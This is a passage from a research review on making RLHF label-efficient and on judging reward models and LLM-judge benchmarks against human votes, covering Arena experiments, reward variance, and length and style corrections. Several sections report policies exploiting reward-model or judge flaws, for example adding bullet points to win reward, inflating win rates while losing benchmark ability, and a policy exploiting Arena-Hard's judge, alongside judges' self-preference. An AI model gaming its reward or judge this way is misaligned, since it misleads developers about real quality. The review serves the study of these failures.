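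Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, propose a similar remedy for a different problem. If a strong answer is always compared with a weak one, it wins nearly every time, so the labels give little information about how good it is. Under earlier guarantees, the number of labels needed could therefore grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues compare new answers with those of a recent policy, which they update at intervals, and prove that the number of labels needed then grows only polynomially. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use a periodically updated policy for comparison, and add a bonus for answers whose internal representations differ from those of answers in past comparisons.

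These results support collecting labels on the policy's current answers more firmly than they support any particular way of choosing pairs. None of them covers the DeepMind algorithm, which updates the policy greedily and uses uncertainty only to decide what to label. The proofs also apply equally to labels from people and from a model, so they don't show whether a gain with a simulated rater would hold with people.

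### Training and testing with the same simulated rater

Asghari and colleagues think their results are "more likely to carry over" to people because human choices, like the simulated rater's, may be more complex than the language models being trained. Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, so the simulated rater's choices are far more complex than the policies' behavior.

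This reasoning answers the objection that the reward model might copy an equally small simulated rater almost perfectly, which would make the task too easy. But a complex rater can still differ systematically from people. This one follows exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, whereas the majority preferences of real groups can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It also has a single set of preferences, and its random errors are independent from one label to the next.

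The more serious problem is that new labels from the simulated rater reveal only where the reward model differs from that rater, while new labels from people can reveal a flaw in the reward model that the policy has started to exploit. An algorithm that learns a rater's preferences from a tenth of the labels may also learn the rater's mistakes just as quickly. If the simulated rater overvalues the phrase "I take full responsibility" in the student's email, for example, every new batch of labels would favor the phrase, and the final test would count it as an improvement.

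A saving is still plausible with human raters, since Anthropic had success with newer comparisons and *AlpacaFarm* ranked training methods accurately. The size of the saving is much less certain, because a gain scored by *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated raters vanished when people judged.

A basic test with human raters would be cheap. Volunteers or contractors could compare responses from the policy trained on 20,000 labels with those from the offline policy trained on 200,000. If the tenfold reduction in labels holds with people, each policy should win about half the time. At the 67 cents per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, 1,000 votes would cost $670 and give a margin of error of about three percentage points. This would test whether people find the two policies equally good, but not whether the method works with human labels.

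Training on human labels would be harder because the algorithm would have to wait for the raters after every batch. Twenty thousand labels make about 310 batches, which would take just over two days of continuous work if a team needed ten minutes for each. One million labels would make 15,625 batches and take more than three months at the same pace. Larger batches would shorten the wait, but the policy would learn from slightly older answers.

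Other researchers can't easily repeat these tests. Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. They leave out the size of the nudge, the strength of the KL penalty and the learning rates, and they use prompts from an internal collection.

### Uncertainty-guided labeling in other experiments

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome did worse than *double Thompson sampling*, which picks two ensemble members at random and compares their top-scoring answers. The researchers used a simulated rater based on Gemini Pro and a much smaller policy, Gemini Nano, which they never updated. They trained only a reward model and used it to select the best of 100 answers. They suggest that choosing the most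 uncertain pair can waste labels on answers already known to be poor. This may matter less in the 2026 algorithm, because its policy keeps improving and stops writing many of those answers.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on answers from 30 open models, with an LLM judge providing the labels. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the pairs each method chose, then measured both on outside benchmarks. The figures below are gains over the same starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

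| How pairs were chosen | Reward model | DPO policy, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Likely best against likely worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |

Choosing uncertain pairs instead of random ones produced a reward model that was at least as good, but a clearly worse policy. DPO learns from the contrast between the two labeled answers, but the answers in uncertain pairs are often similar in quality. The DeepMind algorithm largely avoids this problem by choosing separate pairs for the reward model and the policy. The reward model learns from uncertain pairs, while most of the policy's updates come from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. A developer who copied only the rule for choosing which pairs to label and used it with DPO might get a worse policy than with random pairs.

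In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, comparing random pairs with selected ones. The selection method picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers that the policy scores most differently. Selection didn't consistently improve win rate, and it made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. The method doesn't use an ensemble, so the result doesn't refute DeepMind's, but it does show that a policy's own probabilities can be a poor guide to which labels are useful.

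Their experiment also shows what can go wrong when the same model labels the training data and judges the results. With a small, weak reward model in both roles, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model, while their average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by more than ten points in the worst cases. A rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro should be much harder to exploit. But DeepMind reported only the simulated rater's win rates and a few sample answers, so its results wouldn't show a loss of ability that the rater missed.

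### AERO and two outside judges

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) adds the kind of outside check that the DeepMind experiment lacks. In its algorithm, the policy writes 20 answers to a prompt, and each of 20 ensemble members picks the one it scores highest. A gold judge labels a pair only if the picks are spread over several answers. If most members pick the same answer, the ensemble supplies the label. In a check of 6,381 ensemble labels, 76% agreed with the gold judge.

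The gold judge, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, also scored the trained policies, as in the DeepMind experiment. AERO needed fewer labels than three other online methods, as measured by the gold judge's win rates. Sending the same proportion of prompts to the gold judge at random gave lower average win rates at every label count compared, so the ensemble's disagreement identified useful prompts.

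Singhal and colleagues then used two judges that were not used in training. The results for the largest policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are below. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble, and COPO adds a bonus for unfamiliar answers. The Arena-Hard scores are corrected for formatting as well as length.

| Method | Labels from the gold judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
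| Starting model | 0 | 29.7 | 17.0 |
| Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.5 | 17.7 |
| COPO | 38,400 | 38.9 | 15.1 |
| SEA | 27,300 | 44.4 | 15.8 |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.4 | 17.2 |

AERO's label savings on AlpacaEval 2 are fairly close to DeepMind's. AERO scored 40.6 after 6,600 labels, about the same as online DPO after 38,400. With a smaller Qwen policy, it scored 13.6 after 6,800 labels, while online DPO scored 12.9 after 64,000. These are roughly sixfold and ninefold savings over a baseline that already trained online. However, these intermediate scores come from single runs, and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, AERO, SEA and COPO finished too close together for a clear winner.

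Arena-Hard shows almost no improvement from any of this training. AERO's policy gained 15 points over the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.2 on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error is about 1.5 points. Arena-Hard's style correction doesn't explain the difference, since the uncorrected score rose only from 18.0 to 19.0. The two benchmarks use different prompts and different versions of GPT-4 as the judge, and either could be responsible. Singhal and colleagues treat AlpacaEval 2 as their main outside measure, but judging by Arena-Hard alone, the 18,300 labels would seem to have made almost no difference. No human raters compared the answers, so it is unclear which judge is closer to people's preferences.

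## Nine reward models compared by the votes of users

When two automatic judges disagree about a policy, as they did about AERO's, people have to decide which is right. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine policies from the same Llama model with the same recipe, changing only the reward model. They entered the policies in Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes. The votes imply that the best policy would beat the original model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies did no better than the original.

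### One recipe, nine reward models

The starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, so there was less room for improvement than in the early systems. The nine reward models ranged from 7 billion to 340 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues chose popular, general-purpose models that scored well on *RewardBench* (2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety and was then the main benchmark for reward models.

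Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Arena visitors, 500 from a general-knowledge test and 500 from a math test. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, at varying levels of randomness for variety. Each reward model then scored all 128,000 answers and produced its own preference pairs. For each prompt, the chosen answer was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The nine datasets therefore differed only in how the reward models had ranked the same answers. DPO then trained a separate copy of the policy on each dataset.

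For six days in September 2024, Arena users compared the nine policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. Each model received about 2,000 votes. About 6,100 people voted, most of them only once or twice, so no individual's taste could have decided the outcome.

The table shows the policies' Arena scores. Its last two columns show how often each reward model picked the answer an Arena user had preferred, and how closely its ranking of 20 well-known chatbots matched the users' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

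| Reward model used in training | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval | Accuracy on single votes | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (original model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – | – |
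| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

The best policy gained 38 points over the original model, which converts to a win rate of 55.4% against it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times as large, scored 50 points above the original, so training with a good reward model and 8,000 prompts closed about three-quarters of that gap.

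The top four policies clearly beat the original, since their intervals lie above the original's. ArmoRM's policy probably improved too, but its interval overlaps the original's, and its 11-point lead means winning fewer than 52 votes in 100. The bottom four intervals almost coincide with the original's, so it's unclear from the votes whether training with those reward models did slight harm or had no effect. The order near the top is uncertain, because the best policy's interval overlaps those of the next three.

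Longer answers and heavier formatting explain little of the gain. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the scores for both, the best policy still led the original by 32 points, a win rate of 54.6%.

The policy trained with the largest reward model scored lowest, and the policy trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much higher than the one trained with its 20-billion-parameter version. A developer who picked the largest reward model would have used the most computing power for no gain.

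### Which measurements predicted the votes

Training nine policies and collecting votes on them is expensive, so Frick and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would have predicted the result. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part has 16,038 Arena votes on answers from the 20 chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

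A reward model's accuracy on individual votes, excluding ties, was the best predictor of the policy's Arena score. The published figures for the nine reward models give a correlation of 0.71 between the two. For agreement on the ranking of chatbots, the correlation with the Arena score is −0.05. Accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones also predicted the score, but less well.

With only nine reward models, the true correlation for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The measured correlation also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which had the highest accuracy and trained the best policies, and it falls to 0.28 without them. Frick and three co-authors had helped create Athene. Blind voting kept this from influencing the users, but the result needs repeating with strong reward models from other groups.

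Even the best accuracy is low. A baseline that prefers longer answers matched users' choices 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, still trained a policy that clearly beat the original. This may be because it was second only to Athene 70B among the nine at recognizing correct answers.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, but this doesn't make a low RewardBench score a good sign. All nine reward models scored well, and small differences among top scorers can easily reflect something other than quality. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, and found that scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which such tuning would explain.

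### Ranking chatbots and labeling answers

A judge can rank models perfectly and still produce nearly useless training labels. Suppose people compare chatbots A and B on 100 prompts and prefer A's answer on 60. A judge also picks A on 60 prompts, but its picks are unrelated to theirs. On average, the judge and the people will both pick A on 36 prompts and both pick B on 16, so they agree on 52. Coin flips would agree with the people on 50, so the judge's labels are barely better than chance even though it gets the ranking and the win rate right.

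When a judge ranks chatbots, its errors on single prompts cancel out, but DPO trains on each label separately. In training, both answers also come from the same policy, so the judge has to tell which of two similar answers is better and can't rely on recognizing the style of a stronger chatbot.

Skywork 27B comes close to this example. It ranked the 20 chatbots better than any of the other eight reward models, but its accuracy on single votes was the lowest, and the policy trained with it did not improve on the original model. InternLM2 7B ranked the chatbots much worse, but the policy trained with it did improve on the original. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary by Frick, Li and colleagues on Arena's website, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and ranking agreement to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

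However, reward models' rankings of chatbots may agree less with users' votes once the chatbots have been trained on preferences. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to 805 prompts. Average scores generally rose with the chatbots' Arena ratings, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, sometimes outscored chatbots that Arena users rated far higher. The other overrated chatbots had also been trained on preferences.

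### The worst category

Frick and colleagues also divided the votes into categories, including coding, math, hard prompts and instruction following. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted its policy's success better than its average score did. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when the score measured accuracy.

They suggest that the policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. An average score hides such areas. Nemotron 340B tied for third among the nine on prompts with instructions, at 61.9%, but was second to last on coding, at 57.9%. Good labels on other prompts can't correct what the policy learns from bad labels on code, and users notice this when they ask for a program.

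The explanation is plausible, but the improvement is small, since the benchmark's overall correlation was already 0.77. Frick and colleagues also had just nine outcomes against which to compare 12 measures, several categories and many ways of combining them, so some combination was likely to fit well by chance.

### What nine DPO runs leave open

The experiment shows which reward models give useful labels for ordinary answers, but it hardly tests how they perform under strong optimization. Picking the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the starting model. The policy never wrote new answers for the reward model to score, so training had little chance to exploit the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues caution that online training may need different qualities in a reward model, and that their results apply to one starting model and one algorithm.

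The votes in PPE, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Arena, so users of another product might have ranked the nine policies differently.

### Which reward models work in online training

Later studies tested reward models in online training, but none of the studies described below had people vote on the policies. Malik and colleagues ran 17 experiments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard online algorithm, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. The table gives ranges for 14 of the reward models. Its last two columns average different sets of skill tests, so they can't be compared.

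| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on PPE's votes | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–63.5% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from its family, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 61.0–61.1% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on another Llama model | 69.5–72.6 | 63.2–63.5% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Training with any decent reward model from the policy's own family raised the score to about 60, and higher RewardBench 2 scores among these reward models brought no further improvement. Policies trained with the other three reward models, which all had poor benchmark scores, scored between 38.0 and 56.4. The benchmark could therefore rule out bad reward models but not identify the best one.

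The three reward models built on another Llama model had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and were the best at picking from 16 answers, yet they barely improved the policy. A developer could not have predicted this from accuracy on PPE's votes either, although that was the best predictor in the Arena experiment. RewardBench 2 scores did predict best-of-16 performance well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

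The Arena votes don't support Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model from the same family as the policy, at least as a general rule. InternLM2 7B helped despite coming from a different developer, while Skywork 8B, which shared the policy's Llama 3.1 base, didn't. The advice may apply only to online training.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher if it gives them nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*. For two answers A and B that the policy writes to the same prompt,

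reward variance = ½ × average of (r(A) − r(B))²

Online training changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below the policy's average. If a reward model scores two answers 0.501 and 0.499, it may rank them correctly, but training hardly changes either probability. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same ranking but a much larger change. The size of the gap affects reward variance but not accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores.

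Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the proxy reward. The proof also rules out a sudden acceleration after a slow start, because the training signal can't grow quickly when the variance is low.

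The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. For example, a reward model that gives every clumsy essay about the same score would be nearly useless for training a weak writer, though it could still be useful for a strong one if it separates brilliant essays from good ones.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with five ordinary reward models, the gold judge, and a version of the gold judge whose scores they had squeezed together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score. Accuracy had a negative correlation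 with the gain, partly because the experiment included the squeezed judge. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

Early in training, policies trained on some of the ordinary reward models even did better than the policy trained on the gold judge. With longer training this advantage disappeared, as their gold scores levelled off or began to fall. A reward model with high variance makes a policy learn faster, but if the reward model is inaccurate, the policy also learns its errors faster.

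The gold judge, ArmoRM, was one of the nine reward models in the Arena experiment. It matched 60.6% of users' votes there, less than one percentage point better than always preferring the longer answer. Individual votes are noisy, and even a panel of strong LLM judges matched only 68.6%, but a gain in ArmoRM's score is still weak evidence that users would notice an improvement. The result about learning speed is safer because the proof holds for any measure of quality.

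### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that some are harmless. If a bad answer is scored too high but its score is still below the policy's average, training still makes that answer less likely. An error on an answer the policy almost never produces also has little effect.

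Some reward errors even help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer, accurate rewards first push it towards that answer. It then stays there for a long time because almost everything it writes earns the same reward. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

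They used this idea to adjust accuracy so that a wrong ranking no longer counts as a mistake if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than plain accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and for some policies the correlations were negative.

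Larger reward models seem to produce better policies when developers keep the training recipe fixed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same policy. The largest produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, even after a correction for style, while training with the smallest tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained clearly better policies than a 1.8-billion-parameter version with similar accuracy on preferences. The nine reward models in the Arena experiment came from different developers who used different data, and these differences can easily outweigh size.

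A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. The two matched 65.2% and 65.1% of PPE's votes and scored almost the same on RewardBench 2. When the researchers used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy's average score on a set of benchmarks improved with the first and collapsed with the second, although the reward rose steadily in both runs.

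Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasons the reward models wrote for their correct choices on PPE. It found 37% of them unsound for the first reward model and 62% for the second. In one illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgment can earn more reward by adding bullet points without making its replies more sympathetic.

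Across the few reward models tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's benchmark scores. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if the reason was also sound. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the reference reasons, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

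## Automatic benchmarks compared with human votes

Arena took six days and 12,190 votes to compare the nine policies. Developers who want a same-day result use an automatic benchmark, in which an LLM judge replaces the voters. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which scored Meta's online DPO runs and AERO's policies, ranked chatbots in nearly the same order as Arena's voters did in 2024. But researchers measured that agreement across chatbots from many developers, so it is weak evidence that the benchmarks would match voters on a single model trained to score well with a similar judge.

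### How the two benchmarks produce a score

AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, presented in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

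Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) sorted 200,000 prompts from Arena visitors into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expert knowledge. The researchers kept prompts with at least six of these qualities and drew two from each of 250 topics. This filtering removes greetings and small talk and leaves mostly technical problems.

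The Arena-Hard baseline is an early version of GPT-4. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution, then rates the two answers on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It rates each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model. Large losses count more than narrow ones. The researchers fit Bradley–Terry scores to the judgments and convert them to win rates against the baseline. Testing one model cost about $20.

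### What a correlation of 0.98 covers

Both groups compared their rankings with Arena's, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings have the same order. The correlation was 0.98 for AlpacaEval across 38 models, after a correction for length, and 0.93 for Arena-Hard across 20 models. Arena-Hard's correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers used only Arena's hard English prompts and corrected both the judge's choices and the voters' choices for style.

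These figures depend on which models are compared and which judge is used. On Arena-Hard's 20 models, AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.92 instead of 0.98. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as Arena-Hard's judge, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.77.

A benchmark can also have a high correlation with human votes and make large errors on individual models. Suppose it puts 37 models in the right order relative to each other but ranks one more model 15 places too high. Its correlation with the true ranking is still 0.97. A developer who trains one model against a judge similar to the benchmark's may produce this kind of outlier.

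This has happened on AlpacaEval. Its designers at first did not correct for answer length because people also preferred longer answers. When they added the correction, the open models trained on preferences fell the most places in the ranking. One was a small Mistral model from Snorkel, whose score came from choosing the best of 16 answers. Before the correction, it won 34.9% of comparisons with the baseline, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 won 15.8%. The correction changed these win rates to 30.0% and 30.2%.

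A benchmark can also rank two models correctly but get the margin wrong. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct won 55.7% of comparisons with the baseline and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger model is therefore 267 Elo points ahead, with an expected win rate of 82% in direct comparisons. In the nine-policy experiment, votes on Arena put it only 50 points ahead, with an expected win rate of 57%. In another run by Li and colleagues, the larger model scored 44.5%, which still implies a lead of 189 points.

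Arena-Hard's margin was therefore about four or five times as large as the voters'. Harder prompts, the extra weight on large losses and the ties in Arena's votes probably explain some of the difference. A ten-point gain on Arena-Hard doesn't mean a model will win ten more votes in every hundred.

### Two preference-trained models from 2024

NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct had the highest score on Arena-Hard in October 2024. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human ratings and about 7,000 human comparisons, then used it to train a Llama model with REINFORCE, a simple online algorithm. The resulting policy scored 85.0, compared with 55.7 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in Li and colleagues' results, a gain of 262 Elo points. The preference labels came from people, so the policy had no direct way to learn GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.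 But the size of the gain is based only on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, and the same benchmark puts the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models about 267 points apart, compared with 50 in human votes.

The other case is a family of small models trained with a variant of DPO. The method, which *SimPO* (2024) introduced, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The loss for a preference pair is

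−log σ(β × chosen average − β × rejected average − γ)

where σ turns a lead into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so its scores depend on length. Averaging removes that direct effect, though the training labels can still favor long answers.

The best SimPO policy in the main results, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 44.7 on AlpacaEval with the length correction, higher than the 40.4 that Dubois and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. On Arena-Hard, the same policy scored 33.8 and Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4. Both benchmarks had correlations above 0.9 with Arena's ranking, yet they ranked these two models in opposite order. The benchmarks use different prompts, but a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have badly overestimated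 the policy.

In the *CHARM* study, reward models sometimes overrated a later SimPO model, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. Its training labels came from ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in the Arena experiment. In a more recent experiment, a policy learned to exploit Arena-Hard's judge.

### The size of the known biases

A simple way to measure a judge's preference for length is to keep the model the same and change its instructions. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers, uncorrected for length, rose from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

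Only some AI judges favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five models using a measure on which zero means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favored longer answers, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, was larger, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76.

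*Auditing the Judge*, published in November 2026 by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University, audits AI judges by starting from human choices instead of a list of suspected biases. The researchers use pairs of answers on which people and judges disagree to find features that might have misled the judges. They then take pairs on which the two agree, rewrite an answer to add one of the features, and count how often the judge's choice changes.

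EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a study that used 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of judgments on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its judgments after the list rewrites and 36.6% when only the length changed.

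The last figure seems to conflict with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o is neutral about length. Both can be true if GPT-4o sometimes switches to the longer answer and sometimes to the shorter one, because the switches would cancel out on average. A switch is an error only if people would have kept their original choice after seeing the same rewrite.

The order of the answers affects strong judges less than it used to, shifting choices by at most 0.04 in Soumik's comparison. Cheaper models can still be unreliable. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred whichever answer came second. But this bias is the easiest to fix, either by randomizing the order, as AlpacaEval does, or by judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does.

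A judge's favoritism towards related models is harder to distinguish from a real difference of opinion. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge Mistral Large against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. All three judges still ranked the five tested models in the same order. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo placed OpenAI's models 0.6 places higher on average than voters did and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

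Recent AI judges have improved on some bias tests. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 0.95 on three of seven, including formatting, without special instructions. Weaker models also did better when asked to criticize and revise their own verdicts. Gemma 4 26B's score on the length test, for example, rose from 0.764 to 0.916.

AI judges from late 2026 still differ considerably from people. *DSArena* (2026), which collects human votes on AI agents that analyze data, compared 500 of these votes with the choices of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each judge agreed with the voters on 66% to 67% of the pairs. The judges gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to clear visuals and presentation. Their rankings of the agents matched the human rankings only loosely.

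The gap was much larger for short stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), 58% of people's votes on separate story qualities favored models that reason before writing. The five AI judge configurations favored those models in 87% to 99% of decisive comparisons.

### Length and style control

AlpacaEval corrects for length with a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributed to the judge's choices. It models the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as σ(z), where

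z = model term + φ × tanh(length difference) + instruction term

The model term represents the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers divide the length difference by its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes extra length matter less as the difference grows. They estimate φ, the effect of length, separately for each model.

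The corrected score is the win rate recalculated with the length term set to zero. Suppose φ is 0.9 and a policy's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.9 × 0.76, or about 0.69. If the other terms are zero, the correction lowers the policy's win rate from 67% to 50%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on its instructions, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% without it. The corrected win rate can still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length that a small Llama model aimed for, and the model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

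The correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut most of them to a few characters. They left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

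Style control on Arena and Arena-Hard extends the same idea to headings, lists and bold text. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Li and colleagues tested the correction by giving the same models different style instructions. The table shows their Arena-Hard scores.

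| Instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | With style control | Gemini 1.5 Flash | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| As much formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| No formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 |

Style control removed the nine points that Llama gained from adding detail. But Gemini's scores still varied by 14 points after the correction, even though the same model wrote all the answers. Either the instructions made some answers worse, or the judge's scores depended on traits that the regression doesn't include.

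A regression can correct only for features that someone has thought to count, and flattery, false confidence and an authoritative tone are harder to count than length or headings. In the audit by Microsoft and Yonsei University, regression on the discovered features corrected only about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias, according to EconoTimes.

The correction can also remove real improvements. If a policy learns to include a missing step in its explanations, its answers get both longer and better, and the regression may attribute part of the gain to length. A style-controlled score estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same style. Users choose between the answers as written, so a developer also needs the uncorrected score.

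### Problems with human votes

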